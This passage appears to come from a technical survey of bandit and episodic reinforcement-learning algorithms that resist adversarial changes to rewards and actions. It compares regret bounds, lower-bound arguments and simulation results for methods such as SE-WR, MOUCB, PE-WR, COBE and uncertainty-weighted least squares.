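Both guarantees contain a term of order KA, which no algorithm can avoid. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument for changed rewards, and Wang and colleagues restated it for ordinary bandits. Neither paper covers changed actions, but the proof needs little adaptation to cover them.

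Suppose an agent faces one of K bandits that differ only in which arm is good. The good arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. Whenever the agent chooses the good arm, the attacker executes another arm instead, using one of its A allowed changes. Until the agent has chosen the good arm more than A times, it receives only zeros and cannot tell which of the K bandits it is in.

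After A·K/2 rounds, with K even for simplicity, the agent cannot have chosen half of the arms more than A times each, because that would take more than A·K/2 rounds. At least half of the arms have therefore been chosen at most A times. If the good arm is among them, the agent has received no reward, although each round could have given a reward of 1. Its regret is then A·K/2 counted by executed arms and at least A·(K/2 − 1) counted by chosen arms. An agent that chooses at random has the same problem, because a good arm whose position is also random is among these rarely chosen arms at least half of the time. The argument does not assume that the agent is ignorant of A, so knowing A does not help either.

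For ten arms, A = 3,000 and a good arm that pays 0.9, every algorithm loses at least 13,500 on some bandit of this kind. MOUCB lost about 48,600 in the simulation, less than four times that amount.

The factor K arises because the attacker can wait to change actions until the agent tries the good arm, so a limited number of changes lasts through the many rounds in which the agent tries other arms. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) considers a weaker adversary, who acts before the agent chooses an arm, and removes the factor K from the regret of an earlier algorithm, which grew as KC.

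### Many similar arms and changing rewards

With thousands of arms, extra regret of order KA may be too high. It can be much lower if the arms have features in common. In a linear bandit, each arm has d known numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every arm, so playing one arm gives information about the others.

The robust phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues works in epochs of increasing length. In each epoch, it selects a small set of arms whose rewards are the most informative about the weights. It plays each of these arms at least a minimum number of times, so that the attacker cannot distort the estimate with a few changes to a rarely played arm. It then estimates the weights using only that epoch's rewards, so that earlier attacks do not carry over, and removes arms using a margin that includes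 C.

With a known limit, the regret is of order

√(dT·log(k/δ)) + C·d^(3/2)·log T

for k arms, leaving out very slowly growing factors. The cost of the attack depends on the number of features and hardly on the number of arms. With 1,000 arms, five features and ten million rounds, d^(3/2)·ln T is about 180, compared with a factor of 1,000 for SE-WR (ignoring constants in both). Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that a cost of order Cd is unavoidable.

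Their guarantee covers attacks that change rewards after the agent has chosen an arm. The imitation argument extends it to changed actions if the noise does not depend on the arm. Mean rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, so one substitution shifts the mean by at most 2, and C = 2A is sufficient. This extension is again derived here and is not a result in the paper. When the features change from round to round, attacks on actions are better understood than defences. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms* (Liu, 2024) presents MOUCB as the defence for ordinary bandits, but its chapter on linear contextual bandits contains only attacks.

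Rewards can also drift without any attacker, as when shoppers' tastes change with the seasons. For this case, Yang, Liu and Lai's *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards* proposes RexpRb, an algorithm that resists attacks on rewards but does not deal with changed actions. It draws arms at random, favouring those that have given high rewards, and restarts at regular intervals to discard outdated results. When it draws an arm whose probability of being drawn has fallen to a new low, it adds a bonus to the reward, which makes it slower to abandon an arm because of a few bad results. The bonus depends on the known attack limit.

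Restarting increases regret under attack, because the attacker could use the whole attack limit in any one interval and the algorithm has to prepare for that every time. The regret bound therefore contains the attack limit multiplied by the number of intervals. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues allowed a total reward change of T^0.861, or about a million when T is ten million, and found sublinear regret. At that T, their settings give only four intervals and almost no drift. The theoretical bound, T^0.931·log T, is also larger than T there, so only the simulation supports the favourable result. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this model, so the imitation argument should extend the guarantee to changed actions, although the paper does not claim this.

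### When the limit is wrong

If the attacker makes more than A changes, the guarantees no longer apply. Wang and colleagues note that SE-WR may then have linear regret. For MOUCB, one can roughly estimate how many changes are enough to cause this.

Suppose the attacker executes the worst arm every time the agent chooses the best one. The best arm's recorded average falls to the worst arm's mean, and the largest difference the agent sees is between the second-best arm and the worst. Ignoring noise, the attack term is just large enough to raise the best arm's index to the second-best arm's mean when N = 2A. After slightly more than 2A changes, the agent prefers the second-best arm.

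In the simulated bandit, with A = 3,000, this attack takes about 6,400 changes once noise is included. The agent then loses 0.1 per round, or about a million over the run. To move the agent to the arm with a mean of 0.6, the attacker must hide four better arms, which takes about 27,000 changes. Neither the theorem nor this attack shows what happens between 3,000 and 6,400 changes.

The damage is likely to be permanent, even if the attacker then stops. SE-WR never restores an arm it has removed. MOUCB's noise margin for an arm depends on how often the agent has chosen that arm and, unlike UCB's, does not grow with time, so nothing makes the agent retry an arm once it ranks below another.

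Linear bandits have a similar breaking point. The version of robust phased elimination that is not given C tolerates a total reward change of lower order than √T. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) shows that an attack with a total change of about T^(4/5) succeeds against it.

Setting A too high is safer but reduces the agent's reward in every run, whether or not an attacker appears. In the simulated bandit, each unit added to A lowers the total reward by about 2 × 0.9 for each of the nine worse arms, or 16.2 in total. A single changed action can directly lower it by at most 0.9. A exceeded the attacker's actual limit by 1,000 changes, which lowered the total reward by about 16,200. If A were around 200,000, or 2% of the rounds, the agent would spend almost the entire run ruling out worse arms.

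Neither algorithm includes a way to find the right value of A. Liu and Lai describe A as a setting the user adjusts to balance performance against robustness. In their example, the agent's decisions travel across a network in data packets that an intruder could alter. An operator of such a system might base A on how many packets an intruder could change before an audit discovered the intrusion, but the accuracy of that estimate would depend on how reliably the audit detects intrusions.

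When no such information is available, Wang and colleagues suggest a default of C = √(T/K) for SE-WR. The attack term KC is then √(KT), which is about the regret that even the best algorithm can have without an attacker when the gaps may be very small. Worst-case regret therefore stays near this level if the attacker changes at most C actions, but it may grow linearly with T if the attacker changes more. For ten arms and ten million rounds, the default is 1,000, half the number of changes that Liu and Lai allowed their attacker.

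## Bandit algorithms that do not know how many actions will be changed

The default of √(T/K) is still a guess at how many actions will be changed, and an operator who guesses too low can permanently lose the best arm. Some algorithms need no guess because their regret bounds depend on the size of the actual attack. These bounds hold for attacks of every size, although the operator cannot know the size in advance.

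An algorithm that does not know the limit on changed actions still cannot withstand unlimited changes. If an attacker executes the worst arm in every round, no algorithm can learn anything, so any guarantee that does not rely on a known limit must get worse as the number of changed actions grows.

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound of T or more is vacuous. Two numbers therefore describe an algorithm fairly well: the attack size at which its bound becomes vacuous, and its clean regret, meaning its regret when there is no attack. The algorithms below were designed for changed rewards, but for rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation argument from the previous section extends their guarantees to changed actions, with A in place of C.

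### Why random choices stop working

The first algorithms for an unknown C are randomized. The one in the 2018 paper *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination method and draws one at random in each round. It draws each copy about half as often as the next faster one. If C is 1,000, a copy drawn in one round out of 1,024 is exposed to only about one unit of corruption on average, because the adversary has to corrupt the rewards before the draw. This copy learns slowly but reliably, and the faster copies drop every arm that it rejects.

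The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) draws arms directly, and draws those with worse records less often. Suppose it draws one arm with a probability of 1% in each of 10,000 rounds, or about 100 times in total. An adversary who must commit before seeing the draws picks 50 rounds and lowers this arm's reward by 1 in each. The expected number of draws in those rounds is only 0.5, so the arm's recorded average falls by about 0.005 on average. An attacker who sees each choice can instead lower the reward by 1 on 50 of the roughly 100 draws, which lowers the average by about 0.5.

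The attack is 100 times as effective, the inverse of the 1% probability. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes the same amplification in algorithms that use importance weighting. These algorithms divide each reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to compensate for some actions being drawn rarely. The division also magnifies any false reward on a rarely drawn action.

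The 2018 method has a similar weakness. Once the attacker has made the fast copies avoid the best arm, only the slow copies still choose it. When that arm is chosen, the attacker therefore knows that a slow copy is in use, and it no longer wastes changes on the fast copies.

Against an adversary who moves first, not knowing C adds fairly little regret. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2019 algorithm's regret is the sum of a term polylogarithmic in T and a term proportional to KC. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) reports a comparable result for linear bandits with d features, with regret of about d√T + d^(3/2)·C when C is unknown. That paper's adversary may know the agent's policy and all past choices, but not the current choice.

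Di and Gu show that an agent can also cope with an attacker who sees the agent's choice, even when the true rewards change adversarially from round to round. Their algorithm replaces the inverse probabilities with a separate measure of how far corruption could move each action's estimate. For k actions, its regret is about √(dT·log k) + dC, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but it needs C as an input.

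### Low clean regret makes an algorithm fragile

Knowing C matters because every algorithm that performs well without an attack has the same weakness as UCB. If its regret without an attack is R, some attack that changes rewards by a total of order R makes its regret linear. Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem, adapted from a 2022 result by He and colleagues on linear bandits.

The argument also works for an attacker who can only change actions, provided there are at least three arms. In the earlier example with means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the attacker can execute arm 3 whenever the agent chooses arm 1. The agent then receives exactly the data it would get in a clean bandit with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, where each choice of arm 1 adds 0.3 to the regret. An algorithm with clean regret of at most R therefore chooses arm 1 at most R/0.3 times on average, and at most 2R/0.3 times with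 a probability of at least one half.

An attacker who can change 6.7R actions thus has at least an even chance of never running out of changes. In that case, the agent loses at least 0.4 in almost every round. If R grows more slowly than T, so does the number of changed actions, but the regret is still linear in T. The 345 changes that misled UCB are an example.

The attack needs even fewer changes when there are more arms. Suppose one arm appears to have a mean reward of 0.5 and the other K − 1 appear to have a mean reward of 0.2. An agent with clean regret R chooses those K − 1 arms at most R/0.3 times in total, so it chooses at least one of them no more than R/(0.3(K − 1)) times on average. If that arm's true mean reward is 0.9, the attacker can hide this by executing another of the 0.2 arms whenever the agent chooses it, which takes on the order of R/K changes. The lowest clean regret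 that any algorithm can guarantee over all gaps is about √(KT), so the attacker needs about √(T/K) changes against such an algorithm, which is the same as the default guess.

Two arms are a special case, because the target is then the worst arm and the attacker also has to make it look better. When the agent chooses arm 1, the attacker always executes arm 2, the target. When the agent chooses arm 2, the attacker executes arm 1 in a small share q of the rounds. If Δ is the gap between the arms, arm 2 now looks better by qΔ. The attacker makes about qT changes when the agent chooses arm 2 and at most R/(qΔ) when it chooses arm 1. The best choice of q brings the total to 2√(RT/Δ). For an algorithm whose clean regret R is about √T, this is of order T^(3/4), so the number of changes is still sublinear but much larger. With a gap of 0.7 and a million rounds, the attacker would have to change about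 9% of the actions.

The trade-off restricts the form a guarantee can take. A regret bound of order T^α + C^β must reach order T when C is about T^α, so β must be at least 1/α. If clean regret is of order √T, the added term must therefore grow at least as fast as C². For a bound of the form T^α·C^β, the same reasoning requires β to be at least 1/α − 1. An algorithm with logarithmic clean regret cannot have a bound that adds a fixed power of C, because an attack with C polylogarithmic in T already causes linear regret.

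Switching to an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards does not avoid the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker who changes rewards can make every algorithm with sublinear regret choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear. Richer models have not avoided the problem either. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) concludes from the same theorem that its rate for a known C cannot in general hold when C is unknown. Its algorithm can safely use an overestimate of C, but this can increase the regret bound.

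### Thompson sampling with a fixed guess

A fixed guess C₀ is a legitimate answer to an unknown limit, and it can be built into other kinds of algorithm. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, do this for Thompson sampling. In the ordinary version, the agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest value. The robust version draws the value for an arm with n recorded rewards from a normal distribution with variance 1/(n + 1) and mean

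(sum of recorded rewards + C₀) / (n + 1)

The added C₀ serves the same purpose as the attack terms in MOUCB and SE-WR. The algorithm chooses at random, but its protection does not depend on hiding the choice from the attacker.

If the attack stays below C₀, the regret is of order √(KT·ln K) + K·C₀. When the attack's size is unknown, Xu and colleagues set C₀ to √(T·ln K / K), which is about 480 for ten arms and a million rounds. Like the default guess for SE-WR, this choice gives no useful guarantee against larger attacks.

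### Phases that assume smaller and smaller attacks

Wang and colleagues call this kind of guarantee "robust-or-not" and propose two algorithms intended to degrade more smoothly. PE-WR (phase elimination with a wider confidence radius) applies the elimination method from the previous section in phases. The first phase lasts K rounds, and the length then doubles with each phase. At the end of each phase, the agent applies SE-WR's rule for removing arms to that phase's rewards only. The margin is the same except that H, which is about log₂ T, replaces T, and an assumed attack Ĉ replaces C. Ĉ is never more than √T/K, and in the later phases it halves from one phase to the next.

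With ten arms and a million rounds, the run has 17 phases. Ĉ is 100 in the first twelve phases, which take up 4% of the rounds, and then falls to 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 in the last five.

While Ĉ is at least C, the best arm is safe. When Ĉ drops below C, the attacker may be able to get the best arm removed, but by then the phases are long and the attack is small in comparison. In a phase of L rounds, an attacker with total reward change C can shift an arm's average by at most CK/L, so the best arm that remains is within about 2CK/L of the one removed. The schedule ensures that L is at least of order T/C at this point. The agent therefore loses at most on the order of KC²/T per round, or KC² over the whole run. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret bound is

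√(KT) + KC²

and its exponents match the lower bound for algorithms with clean regret of order √T.

The published proof has a gap. It covers only attacks up to √T/K, the largest value that Ĉ takes, and omits larger ones on the ground that the bound is vacuous for them. But KC² does not reach T until C is √(T/K), so in the example the bound is unproved for attacks between 100 and 316. Raising the maximum of Ĉ to √(T/K) should close the gap and add only a logarithmic factor to the clean regret.

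### Choosing among several guesses

The second algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR-Stop, or 20 copies for a million rounds. The copies are set for attacks of size 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each round, a selector draws one copy, that copy chooses an arm, and the selector uses the reward to evaluate the copy. The selector should come to favour the copy with the smallest setting above C, because lower settings are unsafe and higher ones are wasteful.

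Selecting a copy is harder than selecting an arm, because a copy improves only when the selector uses it. Suppose the selector reserves a share p of the rounds for every copy. This costs about pT rounds per copy. A good copy that gets only this share learns more slowly, and its regret of √(KCT), scaled up to the whole run, becomes √(KCT/p). With p = T^(−1/3), the first cost is T^(2/3) and the second is

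√(KC)·T^(2/3)

This bound is for the selector EXP3.P and again leaves out logarithmic factors. Another selector, CORRAL, gives a bound of KC·√T. Both bounds apply to expected regret, and their exponents match the lower bounds for products of powers of T and C.

The version of SE-WR-Stop with regret √(KTC) becomes useful here. The other version's bound, written as a product, is C·√(KT). Under the two selectors, this becomes C·√K·T^(2/3) and KC²·√T, which are worse than the first version's bounds under the same selectors by factors of √C and C, respectively.

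The selectors are themselves randomised algorithms that an attacker who sees their choices can exploit. Wang and colleagues obtain their bounds from a general lemma on model selection and do not separately analyse attacks on the selector. For EXP3.P, a rough calculation suggests that the result still holds. EXP3.P chooses each copy with probability at least about T^(−1/3), so an attacker can amplify each unit of reward change by at most about T^(1/3). The additional regret is then about C·T^(1/3), which stays below √(KC)·T^(2/3) until C is well past the point where that bound becomes vacuous.

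### Ten arms and a million rounds

The table compares the bounds for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The full bounds are all higher, and the values are not predictions of regret. The last two columns use the formula √(KT) + K·C₀ for SE-WR-Stop with a fixed guess C₀. A dash means that the bound is vacuous or that the guess was too low.

| Attack C | PE-WR | Selection with EXP3.P | Selection with CORRAL | Fixed guess 316 | Fixed guess 2,000 |
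|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 6,300 | 23,200 |
| 10 | 4,200 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6,300 | 23,200 |
| 100 | 103,000 | 316,000 | – | 6,300 | 23,200 |
| 300 | 903,000 | 548,000 | – | 6,300 | 23,200 |
| 900 | – | 949,000 | – | – | 23,200 |
| 2,000 | – | – | – | – | 23,200 |
| 5,000 | – | – | – | – | – |

The bounds become vacuous at C = √T/K (100) for CORRAL, √(T/K) (316) for PE-WR and T^(2/3)/K (1,000) for EXP3.P. These limits correspond to changing the action in 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.1% of rounds. CORRAL's bound is never better than PE-WR's when C is at least 1. EXP3.P's bound is better than PE-WR's only when C is above about 215, where it already allows the agent to lose 46% of the largest possible reward.

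Neither construction compares well with a fixed guess. For small attacks, PE-WR's bound is at best half the bound for a guess of 316, and the missing constants could easily reverse that difference. At C = 300, PE-WR's bound is more than 140 times higher. The bound for a guess of 2,000 is smaller than the bound for selection with EXP3.P at every attack size in the table, and it remains useful for attacks twice as large.

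The reason is the trade-off between clean regret and robustness. An algorithm with clean regret R must fail at an attack of order R/K, and a fixed guess of C₀ = R/K withstands attacks up to about that size. The lower bounds establish only where an algorithm has to fail. They do not require its regret to rise gradually before then, as it does in the bounds for PE-WR and model selection. On worst-case guarantees alone, an operator who knows nothing about the attacker would do better to decide how much reward to give up for protection and set C₀ accordingly. In the example, accepting a clean loss of about 5% would allow a guess of nearly 5,000, ignoring constants.

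The case for the adaptive algorithms therefore depends on how they perform in practice. Wang and colleagues expect PE-WR to do better than the default guess when the attack is small, and it did so with no attack in the ten-arm simulation described earlier. At C = 6,000, both new algorithms did better than the multi-layer method from 2018. At C = 9,000, only model selection still had sublinear regret. In a second bandit, where the best arm led by 0.2 instead of 0.05, PE-WR also had sublinear regret at every attack size.

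The theorems do not explain these results, because the smallest attack in the simulation was C = 3,000. For ten arms and 200,000 rounds, PE-WR's bound becomes vacuous at C = 141 and EXP3.P's at C = 342. The attacker used a method that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB, and this method may not be the best attack on an algorithm that works in phases.

An attacker who knows PE-WR's schedule could change fewer actions. In the first of these bandits, the removal margin first falls below the largest gap in the eleventh phase, when the agent plays each arm 1,024 times. With δ = K/T, the margin is then about 0.34. If the attacker executes the worst arm in about 880 of the 1,024 rounds in which the agent chooses the best arm, the best arm's average falls to about 0.51. Ignoring noise, this is low enough for PE-WR to remove the best arm permanently. The damage is small because the agent still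 has an arm with a mean of 0.85. It loses at least 0.05 per round, or about 9,000 over the remaining 180,000 rounds.

### Accepting a small constant loss

In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2020) aims for a competitive ratio of 1 − ε instead of sublinear regret. This means the agent should collect at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best arm's total reward, minus an amount that grows more slowly than T. If ε is 0.05, the agent may lose 5% of that reward however long it runs. In return, the guarantee holds for every attack whose total reward change grows more slowly than T, and the agent does not need to know C.

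Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Zuo shows that for any algorithm, some sublinear attack keeps the algorithm's competitive ratio below 1 by a constant amount. Either the algorithm has linear regret even without an attack, or its regret without an attack is sublinear and an attack of the same order as that regret is enough to cause this loss.

The simpler of the two defences is the smoothed myopic response. In every round, the agent plays the arm with the highest recorded average, except that it plays each of the other arms with a fixed probability ρ. Unlike UCB, it never reduces its exploration. After t rounds it has played every arm at least about ρt/2 times, so the attack can shift an average by at most 2C/(ρt). This bound shrinks towards zero if C grows more slowly than t, and the best arm eventually has the highest recorded average again.

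Randomness helps here even though the attacker sees every choice. Because the agent chooses every arm with at least a fixed minimum probability, it keeps collecting new data on each one until they outweigh the false data. The agent therefore recovers from an attack of any finite size if the run is long enough, whereas PE-WR and SE-WR never take back an arm they have removed.

Recovery can take millions of rounds. The proof sets ρ = ε/(2K), which is 0.0025 for ten arms and a 5% loss. For an arm with a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, it guarantees the correct ranking only after 16C/(0.1ρ) rounds, or 64 million. The constants are cautious, but even a rough estimate of C/(0.1ρ) gives four million. The guarantee therefore offers no protection against this attack in a run of a million rounds, and a fixed guess of C = 2,000 would be better.

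Zuo tested the method over 100,000 rounds with two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker could change 1,000 units of reward and turned every success of the better arm into a failure until this budget ran out. More exploration led to faster recovery but less reward later.

The attack lasts for about 2,000 choices of the better arm, and that arm's average then needs about 1,333 more choices to climb from 0 back to 0.2. Until then the agent chooses the better arm only with probability ρ, so the attack and recovery together take about 3,333/ρ rounds. With ρ = 0.1, this is a third of the run, and the agent loses about 11,000 of a possible 50,000 in reward. With ρ = 0.02, it would take 167,000 rounds, and the run ends before the agent recovers. The loss is smallest when ρ is about 0.18, but the agent still loses about 9,000, or 18%.

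Zuo's second defence, the quantal response, explores promising arms more often than others. It chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(λψ), where ψ is the arm's recorded average divided by the highest recorded average. A larger λ means less exploration. The guarantee is the same as for the first defence, but the paper's pseudo-code sets λ to 2·ln(K/ε), while its proof needs 2K/ε.

For ten arms and ε = 0.05, these values are about 10.6 and 400, and neither is satisfactory. With 10.6, the algorithm can miss its target even when nobody attacks. If the best arm gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0.79, the agent chooses one of the nine almost half of the time and loses about 10% of the reward. With 400, if an attacker has pushed an arm's average down to zero, the agent has only about an e^(−400) chance per round of trying that arm again, so in practice it never does.

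## Learning in environments with states when some episodes are corrupted

In an environment with states, a single changed action can ruin the reward for the rest of an episode. Suppose a delivery robot has ten steps per episode and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a customer's door. At the second step it chooses to turn right, which would take it to the door, but an attacker makes it turn left into a dead end. The robot then gets no reward for the remaining eight steps.

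The damage to the robot's records is smaller. The robot can see that it is in the dead end, so its records there are correct. The only false record is for turning right, but both its reward and its next state are wrong. For each of an action's n records, many learners add the reward to the estimated value of the next state, then average these sums to judge the action. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a sum can be as high as H, so one false record can shift the average by up to H/n, compared with 1/n in a bandit. The error then spreads through the Bellman equation to every earlier state from which the robot can reach that turn.

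False next states are also harder to handle in theory. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reviews results for adversaries with no limit. If the adversary can choose new rewards for every episode but not the transition probabilities, some algorithms still keep their regret near √T. If it can choose the transition probabilities too, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The regret of all the defences below therefore grows with the size of the attack.

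### Changed actions as corrupted episodes

Most of these defences are designed for an adversary who can replace the rewards and transition probabilities of the whole environment in some episodes, which is a broader threat than changed actions. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* notes that an attack on actions is a special case of this threat. Executing a′ instead of a in state s has the same effect as if a briefly had the reward and transition probabilities of a′. A defence against corrupted environments therefore also works against changed actions, as long as its guarantee covers an attacker who sees the chosen action.

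Guarantees against an adversary who moves first are not enough, because they count every change the adversary prepares as corruption, even if the agent never triggers it. For example, an interceptor who is ready to replace right turns in each of a million episodes counts as corrupting all of them, even if the robot turns right in only 100.

Below, T is the number of episodes, and S and N are again the numbers of states and actions. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

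### Running several learners at once

The simplest defence resembles MOUCB and SE-WR. It builds on UCBVI, a standard algorithm that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its records and works backwards from the last step to compute Q-values. UCBVI adds a margin of about H·√(ln(…)/n) to each Q-value, which shrinks as the number of records n grows. If the attacker can change at most A actions, the defence adds a further A·H/n to cover the direct effect of the false records on the average. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) instead limits the number of corrupted episodes, C. Up to CH records may then be false, so the extra term is about C·H²/n.

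When the limit is known, Wei and colleagues give the regret of such an algorithm as √(SNT) + S²N + SNC, multiplied by powers of H and logarithmic factors. The wider margin does not rely on randomness, so this defence should also work against an attacker who sees the chosen action, as SE-WR does in bandits.

The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, SUPERVISED.C, does not need to know C. It extends the layered bandit method from 2018, in which slower learners are exposed to less of the corruption and correct the faster ones. In SUPERVISED.C, learner ℓ keeps the data from about one episode in 2^ℓ. For every state and step, a learner may choose only from the actions that the next slower learner has not ruled out.

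Environments with states create two problems that the bandit method did not have. The first is that choosing evenly among the remaining actions, as the bandit method does, can take exponentially long to find a reward. Suppose that at each of ten steps only one of five actions leads onwards, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent choosing at random reaches the reward about once in ten million episodes. Learners in SUPERVISED.C therefore choose the action with the highest upper bound on its value, as UCBVI does.

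The other problem is that a slow, reliable learner may never visit the states where a fast learner makes mistakes. Every episode therefore starts with the fastest learner, and at each step control passes from the current learner ℓ to a slower learner n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH). The slower learner continues from the state the faster one reached, and the last learner in control keeps the episode's data.

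Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

C·H^3.5·√(SNT) + H⁶·N·(S²C + SC²)

where one changed action corrupts at most one episode. The algorithm runs efficiently, but C multiplies √T, so the bound is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than √T. Lykouris and colleagues let the adversary see the probabilities with which the agent will choose a policy, but not the policy it draws. An interceptor who sees the actions could single out the slow learners, as with the 2018 method.

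Wei and colleagues reduce regret under corruption to √T + C, ignoring factors of S, N and H. Their algorithm, COBE, also runs copies of an algorithm that needs to know the corruption limit. Each copy assumes a different limit, and COBE draws one at random each episode. Each time the assumed limit doubles, COBE is half as likely to draw the copy, which therefore faces half as much of the corruption. As a result, copies that assume higher limits hardly need wider margins than the others. COBE compares the copies' rewards after adjusting for how often it drew each one. If a copy does worse than one with a higher assumed limit by more than their regret bounds allow, its own limit must be wrong, and COBE drops it.

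Wei and colleagues divide rewards by H and measure corruption as H times the largest change in the sum of the reward and the next state's value. A changed action therefore adds at most H + 1 to C. Their adversary decides using past episodes only, so the √T + C guarantee gives no useful protection against an interceptor. Changing how COBE draws its copies would not solve this. A bandit is a special case of an environment with states, so the trade-off from the previous section still applies. If the limit is unknown and clean regret is of order √T, the added term must grow at least as fast as A².

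### Eliminating whole policies

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* reaches this rate, √T + C², against an attacker who sees the agent's actions, using an algorithm called BrutePolicyElimination-RL. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* mistakenly credits the result to BARBAR-RL, another algorithm from the same paper that covers only an adversary who moves first.

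Both treat every policy as an arm of a huge bandit. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁶⁹) policies, far too many to try one by one. A subroutine called ESTALL stores the rewards and next states observed for each state-action pair, and simulates a policy by drawing from these records. It runs the policy in the real environment only if the simulation runs out of records too often. The number of episodes needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

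Corrupted transitions can lead ESTALL to look for data in the wrong places. If ESTALL takes longer than it should in a clean environment, BrutePolicyElimination-RL treats this as a sign of a large attack, discards the data and starts again. Otherwise it removes policies with low estimated values, using a margin wide enough to keep the best policy as long as the total corruption is at most about √(HT).

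The regret bound has separate terms for the total reward corruption Cʳ and the total transition corruption Cᵖ, both summed over steps:

S²·N^1.5·H²·min(√H, √(SN))·√T + (Cʳ)²/(SNH³) + SNH·(Cᵖ)²

A changed action adds at most 1 to Cʳ and at most 2 to Cᵖ, which sums the absolute differences between the two actions' transition probabilities. The sum reaches 2 when the two actions never lead to the same state. The last term is therefore at most 4SNH·A². In the example with ten states, it is 100 million times the reward term, so in this analysis nearly all of the loss comes from false next states.

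The algorithm is not practical because it still has to simulate every policy, so its computing time grows with the number of policies. Its theoretical value is in showing that a learner can withstand an interceptor without knowing the limit, and that the resulting loss can grow as A².

### Giving less weight to uncertain records

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, assume a known limit on the size of the attack. In return, their method's regret grows only linearly with that size, even if the attacker sees each action, and the method can handle large state spaces. In the linear version, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d numerical features of each state-action pair. A table of S states and N actions is the special case d = SN.

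When actions have features in common, widening the margin may not be enough. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has only one feature. In each of the first 100 rounds, the agent chooses between the feature values +1 and −1, and after that between +0.01 and −0.01. The reward is w times the feature value, without noise, and the true w is 1. They corrupt the rewards in the first 100 rounds as if w were −1. An attacker who swaps the two actions in those rounds has exactly the same effect.

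An ordinary least-squares learner now estimates that w is close to −1. The 100 false records count as 100 units of evidence, and each later round adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 units against them. The estimate therefore stays negative for a million rounds, during which the agent chooses −0.01 and loses 0.02 per round, or 20,000 in total. A wider margin does not help because it raises the upper bounds of both actions equally.

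Uncertainty weighting gives each record a weight that depends on how uncertain the learner was about the chosen action at the time. With a single feature φ, the learner chooses w to minimise

w² + the sum of (w·φ_t − r_t)² / σ_t²

where

σ_t² = max(1, u_t/α), u_t = |φ_t| / √Λ_t, Λ_t = 1 + the sum of φ_s²/σ_s² over earlier rounds s

Here u_t is the uncertainty and Λ_t is the weighted evidence so far. With several features, Λ_t becomes a matrix and u_t = √(φ_tᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ φ_t). The parameter α is inversely proportional to the known corruption limit, which Ye and colleagues call ζ. In the example, each swap changes the reward by 2, so ζ = 200, and we can take α = 1/200.

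In the first round, u is 1 and σ² is 200, so the false record has a weight of 1/200. The weights rise slowly, so after 100 rounds the false records amount to about 0.56 units of evidence instead of 100. In the next round, the feature value is 0.01 and Λ is about 1.56, so the uncertainty is 0.008 and the weight is 0.625. The estimate becomes positive after about 8,300 further rounds, in which the agent loses about 166 instead of 20,000. If losses are counted by the actions the agent chose, both methods also lose up to 200 during the attack.

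The method works because a record's weight times its uncertainty is at most α. A total corruption of ζ can therefore shift the estimated reward of any action by at most αζ times the learner's uncertainty about that action. Since α is proportional to 1/ζ, αζ does not grow with ζ, and a modest increase in the margin covers the shift. However, the learner also gives less weight to uncorrupted records from unfamiliar actions, so it learns about them more slowly.

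In an environment with states, the CR-LSVI-UCB algorithm of Ye and colleagues replaces r_t with the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It fits this sum for the last step first and then works backwards. The same weight thus limits the damage from a false reward and from a false next state. For a linear environment in which the total reward per episode is at most 1, the regret is of order

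√(TH²d³) + ζHd

This ζ bounds the total corruption over all episodes at each of the H steps. With rewards divided by H, a changed action adds at most 1 + 1/H to the corruption at its step. If the attacker makes all its changes at the same step of different episodes, the bound, converted back to rewards of up to 1 per step, is H²·√(Td³) + H(H+1)·d·A. If it spreads them evenly over the steps, the second term is H times smaller.

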